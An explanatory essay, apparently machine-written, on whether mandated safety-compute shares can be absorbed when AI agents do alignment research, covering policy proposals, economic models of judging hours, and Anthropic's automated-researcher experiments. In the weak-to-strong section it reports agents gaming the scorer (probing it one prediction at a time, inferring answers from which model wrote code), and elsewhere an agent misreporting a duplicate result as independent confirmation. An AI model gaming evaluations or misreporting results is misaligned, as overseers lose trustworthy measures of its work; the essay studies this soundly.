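# Absorptive Capacity Limits on Mandated AI Safety Research Done by AI Agents

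## Safety shares and AI research agents

A safety share is a minimum fraction of an AI developer's computing power or research budget that must go to safety research. Researchers have asked for such minimums since at least 2024, and the idea returned in 2026 during a debate about whether governments should slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Safety research covers any work that makes AI models less likely to cause harm. Much of it is alignment research, which aims to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend and to check whether it does. An alignment researcher might train a model to conceal a bad habit and then see which auditing methods expose it. Other safety researchers assume that alignment may fail, and build monitors and restrictions to contain a misbehaving model.

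People used to do nearly all of this work, but research agents now do a growing part of it. A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps, including reading papers, writing code, running experiments and writing up the results. It runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a program or starting a test, then ordinary software executes the action and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next action. In a 2026 report on the automation of AI research, the think tank IFP describes a project at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which agents proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The agents improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days.

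That was one project, and its progress could be measured by a single number. Anthropic graded a broader set of its own research tasks, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means roughly that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude ran none of the measured work entirely by itself. The grading deserves some caution because Claude studied how the tasks were done and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

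### How a lab divides its compute

"Compute" means computing power, which in practice is time on specialized chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) divides the compute of a frontier lab (a developer of the most capable models) into three uses: running trained models for paying customers, capability research (building more powerful models and finding better ways to build them), and safety research. All three draw on one supply of chips. Anthropic, in a company filing that Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A rule that gives more compute to safety therefore leaves less for customers or capability research.

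Research agents fit a little awkwardly into this scheme because an agent working on an alignment experiment uses inference compute (compute for running a trained model rather than training it), just as a paying customer does. The chips perform much the same operation in both cases. Only the purpose of the task makes it safety research, and an outsider has to learn that purpose from the developer's records.

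### The proposals

The fullest plan for a safety share is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and drafts policy for it. Under the plan, the US government would require frontier companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and, eventually, at least 25% to safety research, leaving about 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start near 5%, so that little would be lost even if a company effectively used all of it for capabilities. Regulators would raise the minimum once the arrangement seemed to yield safety progress without too much capability progress. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. Auditors with extensive internal access would check the allocation, and companies would have to publish the safety work,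 so that any company that slipped capability research into it would be sharing that research with competitors.

The AI Futures Project does not expect the boundary to hold perfectly. When it modeled the full 70% and 25% minimums, it assumed that the safety compute would speed up capabilities as much as giving another 5% of compute to capability research. It calls the whole plan tentative, the product of less than a week's brainstorming. It would like companies and the government to try a pilot safety minimum of roughly 5% to 20% first.

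In November the same group published a different design in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which would cap capability research without guaranteeing a minimum for safety research. Each company would log its computing jobs, classify them and disclose the totals, and an independent auditor would verify the disclosure. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year.

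A cap and a floor put different pressures on a safety team. In an invented example disclosure from Larsen and Dean, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Customers gain 32 of the 45 points freed, while research with minimal effect on capabilities rises only from 4% to 11%. A developer that has run out of good safety projects can therefore sell its spare compute to customers under a cap, but under a floor it has to find more safety projects, or at least work that can pass as safety research.

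Either design needs a line between capability research and everything else. The line is hard to draw because some work, such as a better method of training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no classification will track the real effects of each project, and they would rather count harmless work as capability research than leave capability research uncounted. Larsen and Dean likewise count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Definitions this strict would keep some sincere alignment research from counting as safety work.

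Other proposals are simpler. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts, and OpenAI had pledged 20% of the compute it then held to alignment in 2023. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would tie the obligation to model capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% would apply at 205 and rise from there. The number comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The cost of safety equipment in a mature industry is a poor guide to how much alignment research a lab could usefully do, but ptd offers the figure mainly as a politically achievable precedent and says it is too low.

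No law or binding agreement appears to require a safety share yet. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish frameworks for managing risk, but IFP found that, as of August 2026, American law required almost no disclosure of how companies divide their compute. IFP lists the split between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment as one topic for future federal guidelines, but does not ask anyone to commit to following them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for legislation in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) groups them under risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI-driven self-improvement, and pacing, with no heading for a safety share. The only precedents Gan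 lists are OpenAI's pledge and the appeal by Bengio and colleagues.

### What labs spend now

The best public baseline comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety research took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. The total excludes compute used to serve customers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also left out of the safety count any work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the classifiers that screen for unsafe use. The company calls the estimate conservative for that reason. It adds that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% figure is a bad measure of how much effort goes into safety. The estimate covers only one week at one company, and no other lab has yet agreed to use the same method.

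Percentages with different denominators can mislead badly, and converting them requires an assumption about how much of a lab's compute goes to research. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research and development takes exactly 73% of all compute, the main figures convert as follows.

| Figure | Stated as a fraction of | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
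|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate, July 2026 | research compute | 4.4% | 6% |
| AI Futures Project, starting minimum | all compute | 5% | 7% |
| AI Futures Project, later minimum | all compute | 25% | 34% |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | research budgets | 24% | 33% |

The last row also assumes that budgets are divided the same way as compute. This is generous, because budgets include salaries, and Bengio and colleagues count ethical use along with safety. Still, the starting minimum is close to what Anthropic already spends, although the duty to publish would make it more demanding than it looks. But if the minimum rose to 25% and companies also had to give customers 70% of their compute, research of every kind would shrink to 30% of compute. Safety would take 25 of those 30 points, or 83% of research compute. The comparable figure at Anthropic in July was 6%.

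Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. One percentage point of that is about $400 million, so raising the safety share from 4.4% to 25% would add about $8 billion a year to safety research spending at one company, at current prices.

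### From experiments to labor

Before research agents, a safety team used compute to run experiments and paid its researchers salaries. The number of researchers limited how many experiments the team could design, and so how much compute it could use. Agents themselves run on compute, so a team that uses them needs compute for the researchers as well as the experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the two purchases with a simple model, borrowed from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to

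(research labor)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

where the labor may come from people or from AI. Doubling the labor alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling the experiments alone multiplies it by about 1.37, and a lab must double both to double its progress. Researchers without compute cannot test their ideas, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. Greenblatt's exponents describe AI software in general, and nobody should lean on them for alignment research. But the model does show why a developer with a much larger safety budget would want more of both inputs, and agents are the form of labor that it can buy with compute.

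The developer could spend some of the money on experiments alone. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety agendas need large amounts of compute, either for scientific work done in advance or for monitoring models while they run. But somebody has to design those experiments, and a safety team's staff cannot grow by a factor of five or six in a few months, whereas the number of agents can. When a lab has to raise its safety spending quickly, the additional compute therefore largely goes to agents and the experiments they run.

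How the money would split between the two is uncertain, and press reports disagree about the one published figure that might help. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12% of the compute in the part of Anthropic's research that AI itself drives, which would mean safety took a larger share there than in Anthropic's research as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven work of every kind took only 12% of all research compute that month, in which case training runs and human-led experiments probably accounted for most of the rest.

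Regulators still have a good reason to set the share in compute, because an auditor can count chip-hours much more easily than ideas. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as ranking compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But compute is only an input. A developer can double its agents' compute in an afternoon, but that doesn't add any people to decide what the agents should work on or whether to believe their results.

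This raises two questions. The first is whether the returns to a larger safety share diminish because too few people can define the projects, oversee them and check the results. That would be a limit on the lab's absorptive capacity, the amount of extra research input it can turn into sound, usable results in a given time. The second is whether agents reduce or worsen compliance theater, activity that satisfies a requirement on paper but does little to serve its purpose. A lab that fills its quota with people has to recruit them first, and people assigned to pointless projects become demoralized, complain or leave. Agents don't have to be recruited, and they have no morale to lose in the ordinary sense.

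## What absorptive capacity means when agents do the research

In management research, Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know. In one study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who began with LISP, partly because the Pascal group better understood the underlying concepts. Because this kind of knowledge builds on itself, a person's expertise changes only gradually, and a firm that neglects a field early on may be unable to catch up later.

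Some firms rely on a few "gatekeepers", people who follow outside work and translate it for their colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal thought a few gatekeepers might not be enough, because their colleagues need a fair amount of background to use the translation. The idea also applies to a safety team's research agents, except that the agents produce the new information inside the lab. Somebody still has to recognize which of it is valuable, understand it and act on it.

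Economists who study foreign aid also use "absorptive capacity" to mean the amount of money a country can spend well. *Aid absorption* (Haider 2018) explains that, in the classical version, each further dollar achieves less once aid passes a certain amount. Common causes include a shortage of trained civil servants and the burden of dealing with many donors and many small projects. *Increased Aid Absorptive Capacity* (Renzio 2005) reports that most studies put the saturation point, after which more aid does net harm, between 15% and 45% of a country's GDP. Renzio also expects a fast increase to reach that point sooner than a slow one, a concern also raised about the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health budget.

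That range is wide enough to call for caution. Aid researchers mostly accept that a limit exists but have had great trouble locating it. Haider found little systematic evidence on where the limits lie. Most of that evidence comes from statistical comparisons of aid with economic growth, which ignore other aims such as raising the consumption of poor households. One study in the review found that public projects begun during a rapid increase in investment were less likely to succeed, but the effect was fairly small.

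In a safety lab, the input is agents and their compute, and the lab absorbs it by producing sound, usable results. A result is sound if its conclusion holds up, and usable if somebody can act on it, for example by changing how the lab trains a model. The amount a lab spends doesn't show whether its results are sound or usable. The simplest measure in the aid literature divides the money a country spent in a year by the money donors offered. Every lab would score 100% on that measure, because agents can use up any amount of compute.

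### Other reasons for falling returns

Returns to a larger safety share could fall even if a lab had all the reviewers it wanted. Good ideas might run out, agents might repeat each other's work, experiments might lack compute, or the research steps might have to be done in sequence.

Ideas have become harder to find in other fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth per unit of that effort has fallen by a factor of 41. A lab in this position needs new lines of research and people who can start them. Even that may only slow the decline, since the economy-wide figures already include the benefit of new products. Alignment is a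 much younger field than semiconductors, so a shortage of ideas is probably not its main problem yet, though agents could work through the easy ones quickly.

Agents already duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents rewriting a piece of software in assembly language while sharing notes and results. Two of them started from the same version, chose the same next step and submitted nearly identical changes two minutes apart, with identical scores. Both noticed the overlap afterward. One recorded it in the shared notes, while the other filed its own copy as an independent confirmation, which would mislead anyone counting the evidence. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated labs working in parallel reached performance milestones sooner than a single lab, but they cost $279.60, compared with $92.00 for the single lab, and used compute less efficiently.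 The missing input is coordination, such as a rule that an agent must claim a task before starting it.

A shortage of compute for experiments is the easiest of these problems to fix under a safety share, because the share consists of compute. Some alignment experiments need models close in size to the lab's best, and a team that has used its whole allowance on agents can't run them. The lab only has to move some of the allowance from agents to experiments.

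Sequential work is harder to speed up. A researcher who wants to know whether a safety method survives a further round of training has to wait for that round to finish. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, compares research with agents to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If workers can divide a fraction p of a job among themselves, and the remainder has to happen in order, then N workers finish faster than one worker by a factor of

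1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

When p is 80%, ten agents finish about 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish more than five times as fast. The work then needs more calendar time or a way to shorten the steps that can't be divided. Liang treats human judgment as the indivisible part of the job, but the limit on judgment and the limit on dividing the work can be separate. Ten more reviewers can share a backlog of results, but they can't make a training run finish sooner.

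A lab could test whether a shortage of judgment is limiting its research by doubling the time that qualified people spend defining and checking projects, while keeping its agents, chips and deadlines the same. A large rise in sound results would mean that judgment had been the limit. If almost nothing changed, the lab should look to the other explanations.

### The limit when people did the work

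When people do the research, a shortage of researchers raises their pay. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that when the US government spent more on research, a significant fraction of the money therefore went into higher wages for people who were already doing it. The effect was strongest in fields related to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

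Later evidence is more favorable to research funding. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used changes in defense budgets to study government research funding across industries in OECD countries and within French firms. In both datasets, employment of research workers rose more than their wages did. A 10% increase in government funding also led private companies in the same industry to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%. Moretti and colleagues suggest that research workers may move fairly easily from other industries and countries. This narrows Goolsbee's claim rather than refuting it, since money still buys little extra research where the people are specialized and nobody nearby can do their job.

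AI safety looks like such a field, at least at the senior level. MATS Research, which trains newcomers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations lacked senior people who could supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers, so organizations with money still turned away talented applicants and hired people who needed almost no supervision. The shortage persisted into 2026. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August, cites an estimate that AI safety fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants because the supply of mentors doesn't grow with demand.

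MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, and a lack of mentors wasn't the only obstacle it heard about. Some larger organizations clearly had room to grow but couldn't get approval to hire. Still, the shortage of mentors is an old complaint. An earlier essay, *How to turn money into AI safety?*, points out that a new hire needs supervision from somebody the organization already trusts, which limits how fast any research group can grow. A commenter on the essay argued that existing groups can't absorb many people because nobody understands the problem well enough to break it into pieces for them to work on.

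### From hands to judgment

Agents almost completely relieve the shortage of junior labor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

The people who remain do different work. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes two systems in which agents ran more than 220 experiments and saved an estimated eight weeks of engineers' time. Staff spent less time running experiments and more time designing evaluations, writing research programs and deciding when to change direction. They also had to ask whether the agent had the right data and whether its score measured what they cared about.

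Judging hours are the hours that qualified people have for specification (turning a question into a project with a goal and a test of success), supervision (steering the project while it runs) and verification (establishing whether the result is correct and means what it is said to mean). Many people don't qualify. MATS's interviewees reported that experienced engineers notice and correct poor design in an agent's code, while junior engineers often accept the code uncritically, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Hiring a hundred graduates might therefore add very few judging hours in the first year.

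*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the same argument about the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as compute and recorded knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the output depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. The amount people can verify limits the value they get from machines. The paper is theoretical and includes no measurements of any lab, but it shows how cheap labor could leave total useful output almost unchanged.

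For a mandated safety share, the argument has three premises:

1. Each useful safety project needs some judging hours.
2. The supply of judging hours grows slowly.
3. Agents cannot replace those hours.

If all three hold, a lab that keeps raising its safety share will eventually get more projects but hardly any more usable results.

The first premise is the least controversial, provided "some" can mean very little. Liang models a task as a long series of decisions. A fraction of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't guess what the person wants. The person has to specify the novel decisions, look over some of the output and correct mistakes. Under these assumptions, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, and a better agent only reduces the effort per decision. Liang calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping", since the assumptions more or less contain the conclusion.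 Machine-checkable results, such as mathematical proofs, would break one of the assumptions and could keep the effort of verification nearly constant however large the task.

The case against the second premise is stronger than its supporters usually admit. Agents free researchers from coding, and researchers can spend some of that time judging. A lab also employs many capability researchers who already understand language models well. If a 25% safety share took most of the lab's research compute, as it would under the AI Futures Project's full plan, those people would have much less to do in their old jobs. The Pascal students in Cohen and Levinthal's example learned LISP quickly because it was close to what they knew, and capability researchers who moved to alignment would have a similar advantage. *Industrializing a small field* also proposes recruiting from outside the lab, by offering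 money to senior academics in neighboring fields and asking what they would need to change direction.

These gains are mostly one-time, however, because researchers can stop coding only once and the pool of people in adjacent jobs is finite. Catalini and colleagues add that judging hours may eventually shrink, because people acquire expertise by doing the routine work that agents now do. A lab that stops hiring juniors saves its mentors' time this year but will have fewer mentors in ten years. The slow-growth premise therefore seems about right over several years, allowing for one sizable jump at the start.

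Most of the disagreement about safety shares is over the third premise. Catalini and colleagues defend it by arguing that AI systems that check other AI systems tend to share their blind spots, so the checks produce unearned confidence. On the other side, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. Choosing ideas and next steps is a central part of judgment, and agents are evidently starting to do it. The same paper also reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, so agents substitute for people unevenly.

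In Liang's simulation of a task where 30% of decisions are novel, an ordinary agent needed 0.84 units of human effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. A more capable agent that caught most of its own errors needed 0.36. Specification accounts for 0.30 of that 0.36, because the simulation assumes that both agents find the same decisions novel. Self-checking alone removes most of the effort of correcting errors but doesn't reduce the effort of saying what one wants. In a separate simulation, where the agent could infer 99% of the person's intentions, total effort fell to 0.06. Whether agents can replace judging hours depends heavily on how well they can work out what a good alignment project would be, as well as on whether people can trust their checks.

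### A minimal model

The simplest way to put numbers on the argument is to say that a lab absorbs either all the projects it runs or as many as its staff can judge, whichever is smaller:

projects absorbed = min(projects run, H/t)

H is the number of judging hours available per week, and t is the number each project needs. A hypothetical lab has 100 qualified safety researchers with 20 judging hours each per week, so H is 2,000. If t is 10, the lab can absorb 200 projects a week. We also assume that each 1% of the lab's compute is enough to run 50 agent projects a week.

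At a 2% safety share, the lab runs 100 projects and absorbs all of them, with half its judging hours to spare. At 4% it runs 200 and has no hours left. At 25% it runs 1,250 projects but still absorbs only 200, so the last 21 percentage points of compute add nothing to what it absorbs. To absorb all 1,250, the lab would have to cut the judging time per project from 10 hours to 1.6, or find 625 qualified researchers. The numbers are made up, and the closeness of 4% to what Anthropic now spends has no significance. The example shows how sharply the answer depends on t, which hardly anyone has measured for safety research.

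*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls this shortfall the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI-driven research needs and the oversight it gets. In the invented lab at 25%, the projects need 12,500 hours of oversight a week and receive 2,000, so the gap is 10,500 hours. The paper lists how often AI-introduced errors escape human review as an open question, so no one can yet say how badly a gap of that size would affect a real lab.

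The formula also levels off, whereas a real lab's curve could rise or fall from that point. It might fall because extra projects take time to sort. If researchers had to spend half an hour on each finished project to decide whether it deserved a proper look, sorting 1,250 projects would take 625 hours and leave time to judge only 137. The lab would absorb fewer results at 25% than at 4%, much as a country can do worse with more aid once its officials spend their days on donors' paperwork.

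Extra projects might also help if agents could sort them. A lab that ran 1,250 projects and had researchers judge the 200 that agents ranked highest would get better results than one that ran 200 and judged them all. The gain depends on how reliably agents can rank safety projects, so the lab would rely on AI judgment for at least part of the evaluation. Freeing researchers' time would help too, but less. If they gave up coding and had 35 hours a week for judging instead of 20, the limit would bind at 7% instead of 4%.

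### How easily agents can replace judgment

The minimum formula assumes that agents can't replace any judging at all. Economists have a more general formula that allows any degree of replacement, called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES form. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily one input can stand in for another. With equal weights on agent labor A and judging hours J, output is

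(½A^ρ + ½J^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A, J and output all start at 1. If the lab buys five times the agent labor and its judging hours stay the same, an elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, and output rises to 1/(½ × 1/5 + ½ × 1), or 1.67. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of A × J, which gives 2.24. At an elasticity of 2, output is 2.62. As the elasticity approaches zero, the formula approaches the minimum formula.

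| Elasticity | Output with 5 times the agent labor | With 25 times | With 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.95 | 2.98 | 3.72 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 2.62 | 9 | 30.25 | none |

Returns diminish in every row, with five times the agents producing far less than five times the output. The dispute is about whether output has a ceiling. Output keeps rising with more agents if the elasticity is 1 or above, but below 1 it can never exceed a fixed multiple of its starting level, however many agents the lab buys. Changing the weights moves this ceiling but doesn't remove it. Someone who holds a strong form of the third premise is in effect claiming that the elasticity is well below 1, while someone who expects agents to take over most checking and project design thinks it is above 1.

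Raising Anthropic's safety share from about 4.4% of compute to 25% would multiply it by 5.7. If most of the new compute goes to agents, the first column of results is therefore the relevant one for an early mandate, and its estimates differ much less than the debate might suggest. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by two thirds. The elasticity matters more later, as cheaper inference lets the same share buy 25 or 100 times as much agent labor.

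No good estimate of this elasticity exists, and the nearest one concerns different inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI labs can substitute research compute for human researchers. They assumed that each lab chooses the cheapest mix of the two, so they could infer the elasticity from how far labs shifted toward compute when researchers became more expensive relative to chips. Their data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

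They got two conflicting estimates. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that researchers and compute replace each other easily. When they instead counted the experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best models, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where adding more of one input doesn't help without more of the other. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper per unit over the decade, while frontier models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive.

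The higher estimate is also less certain. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but whether there is a ceiling depends on whether the estimate is above or below 1. They also had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls their findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

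Better data of the same kind still wouldn't settle the question about safety research. Whitfill and Wu's "labor" combines writing code with deciding whether to believe the result, and their data end before agents did much of either. An estimate for the hours spent judging results would have to separate the two. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch, which knows of no good estimate for AI research and falls back on an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. In the equal-weight formula, 0.7 would cap a lab at about five times its original output. But factory machines don't learn to inspect their own products nearly as fast as AI models have improved, so the analogy is weak support for any particular ceiling.

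A survey might be the quickest way to learn more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The same questions would work for a safety team, with agents and judging hours as the inputs. But doubling is too small a change, because no manager can guess finely enough to distinguish the results. With twice the agent labor and the same judging hours, output rises to 1.33 times its current level at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41 at 1 and 1.46 at 2. With 25 times the agent labor, the multiples would be roughly 2, 5 and 9, which a manager who has worked with agents for a year might be able to tell apart.

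## Specifying alignment projects for agents

Specifying a project takes judging hours before any agent starts work. For example, an agent given only the research question "Reduce hallucination" could train a model to refuse every request, and the model would never make anything up.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave their agents a much fuller specification. The goal was for a model answering from a document to assert only what the document supports, while remaining useful. The specification listed the benchmarks (standard tests with a scoring rule) used to measure progress, with the model's current score on each. The team also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to test whether improvements carried over to new material. To prevent shortcuts, it barred agents from training on benchmark data or copying answers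 from a stronger model, and the scoring gave no credit for refusing to answer or for rejecting every claim.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some tasks are much easier to specify than others. Jan Leike, a co-author of the first experiment below, wrote about "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in 2024. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) defines a crisp task as one with clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. According to *Benchmarking Real Work*, a series on evaluating AI capabilities, this can happen because the goal is unclear or because it is clear but hard to check.

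Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture contain a bus, but people still recognize buses. The difficult cases are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that agents' errors on these tasks could go unnoticed.

Crisp tasks take little human time to delegate because people write the specification only once. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours writing a scoring rule, and agents then make 1,000 attempts. That is 36 seconds of human time per attempt, and another 1,000 attempts would require no additional human time. If a person instead had to read each attempt for ten minutes, every 1,000 attempts would take 167 hours.

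Fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research. Developers can't safely release a model just to see whether it will do something harmful, so researchers measure proxies, such as the model's honesty in a staged conversation, and then have to judge how much the proxy reveals. Both of Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers concern problems for which someone had already found a proxy that software could score.

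### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the April 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, in which agents far outscored two human researchers. The research problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

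The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student taught by the weak model − weak teacher) / (student taught with correct answers − weak teacher)

Each term is a score on the same test. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, then a student that reaches 70% after learning from the weak teacher has a PGR of 0.5. (These percentages are invented.)

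Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings, storage for code and access to a server that scored its submissions. They reached 0.97 in five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. The transfer results are therefore better evidence than the 0.97 score. The best method scored 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code, which is still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code.

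Anthropic also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems. The improvement was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. This was an early trial of a single idea with a simple scoring method, so it doesn't show that such ideas can't transfer. But Wen and colleagues observed that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they had. In the previous section's terms, the result was sound on the stated problem but not yet usable for improving a production model.

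The agents in the experiment made much more progress when the team gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point. The team suggested that one agent try interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that another try reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

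More detailed guidance made the agents' results worse. When the team prescribed a workflow (propose ideas, make a plan, write the code and so on), the agents did worse than with no workflow, because the fixed order pushed them into full experiments before they had tried a small test. A pool of specific ideas that Claude generated in advance also led to much worse results. Both findings come from development runs that the team didn't repeat at full scale.

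Nine vague hints take very little time to write. Closing off shortcuts took far more effort. The team removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces and balanced the coding problems so that difficulty didn't give away the answer. The agents found other routes:

- On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher altogether.
- On coding, agents ran the programs against tests they had written, or worked out which AI model had produced each program and how often that model was right.
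- Agents changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct answer to that item.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and patching the environment led to new ones. Capping submissions helped only when agents were limited to about ten in hundreds of hours. The team used the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to game. Anthropic detected and disqualified the hacked entries, but the episode suggests that people can't finish a specification before the agents begin, because they have to see how agents break it and then revise it.

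People chose the problem for the experiment, built the tests and repaired them. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, left out this work when it described proposing research directions as the only meaningful role people had played. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations.

### Ten alignment failures

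In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train bad behavior out of small open models. They worked on ten failures, which make up a good list of alignment tasks that researchers have made crisp:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, or complying with a harmful request in disguise
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output
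- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and write a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After another model checked the code against the rules, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score.

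The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the team calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

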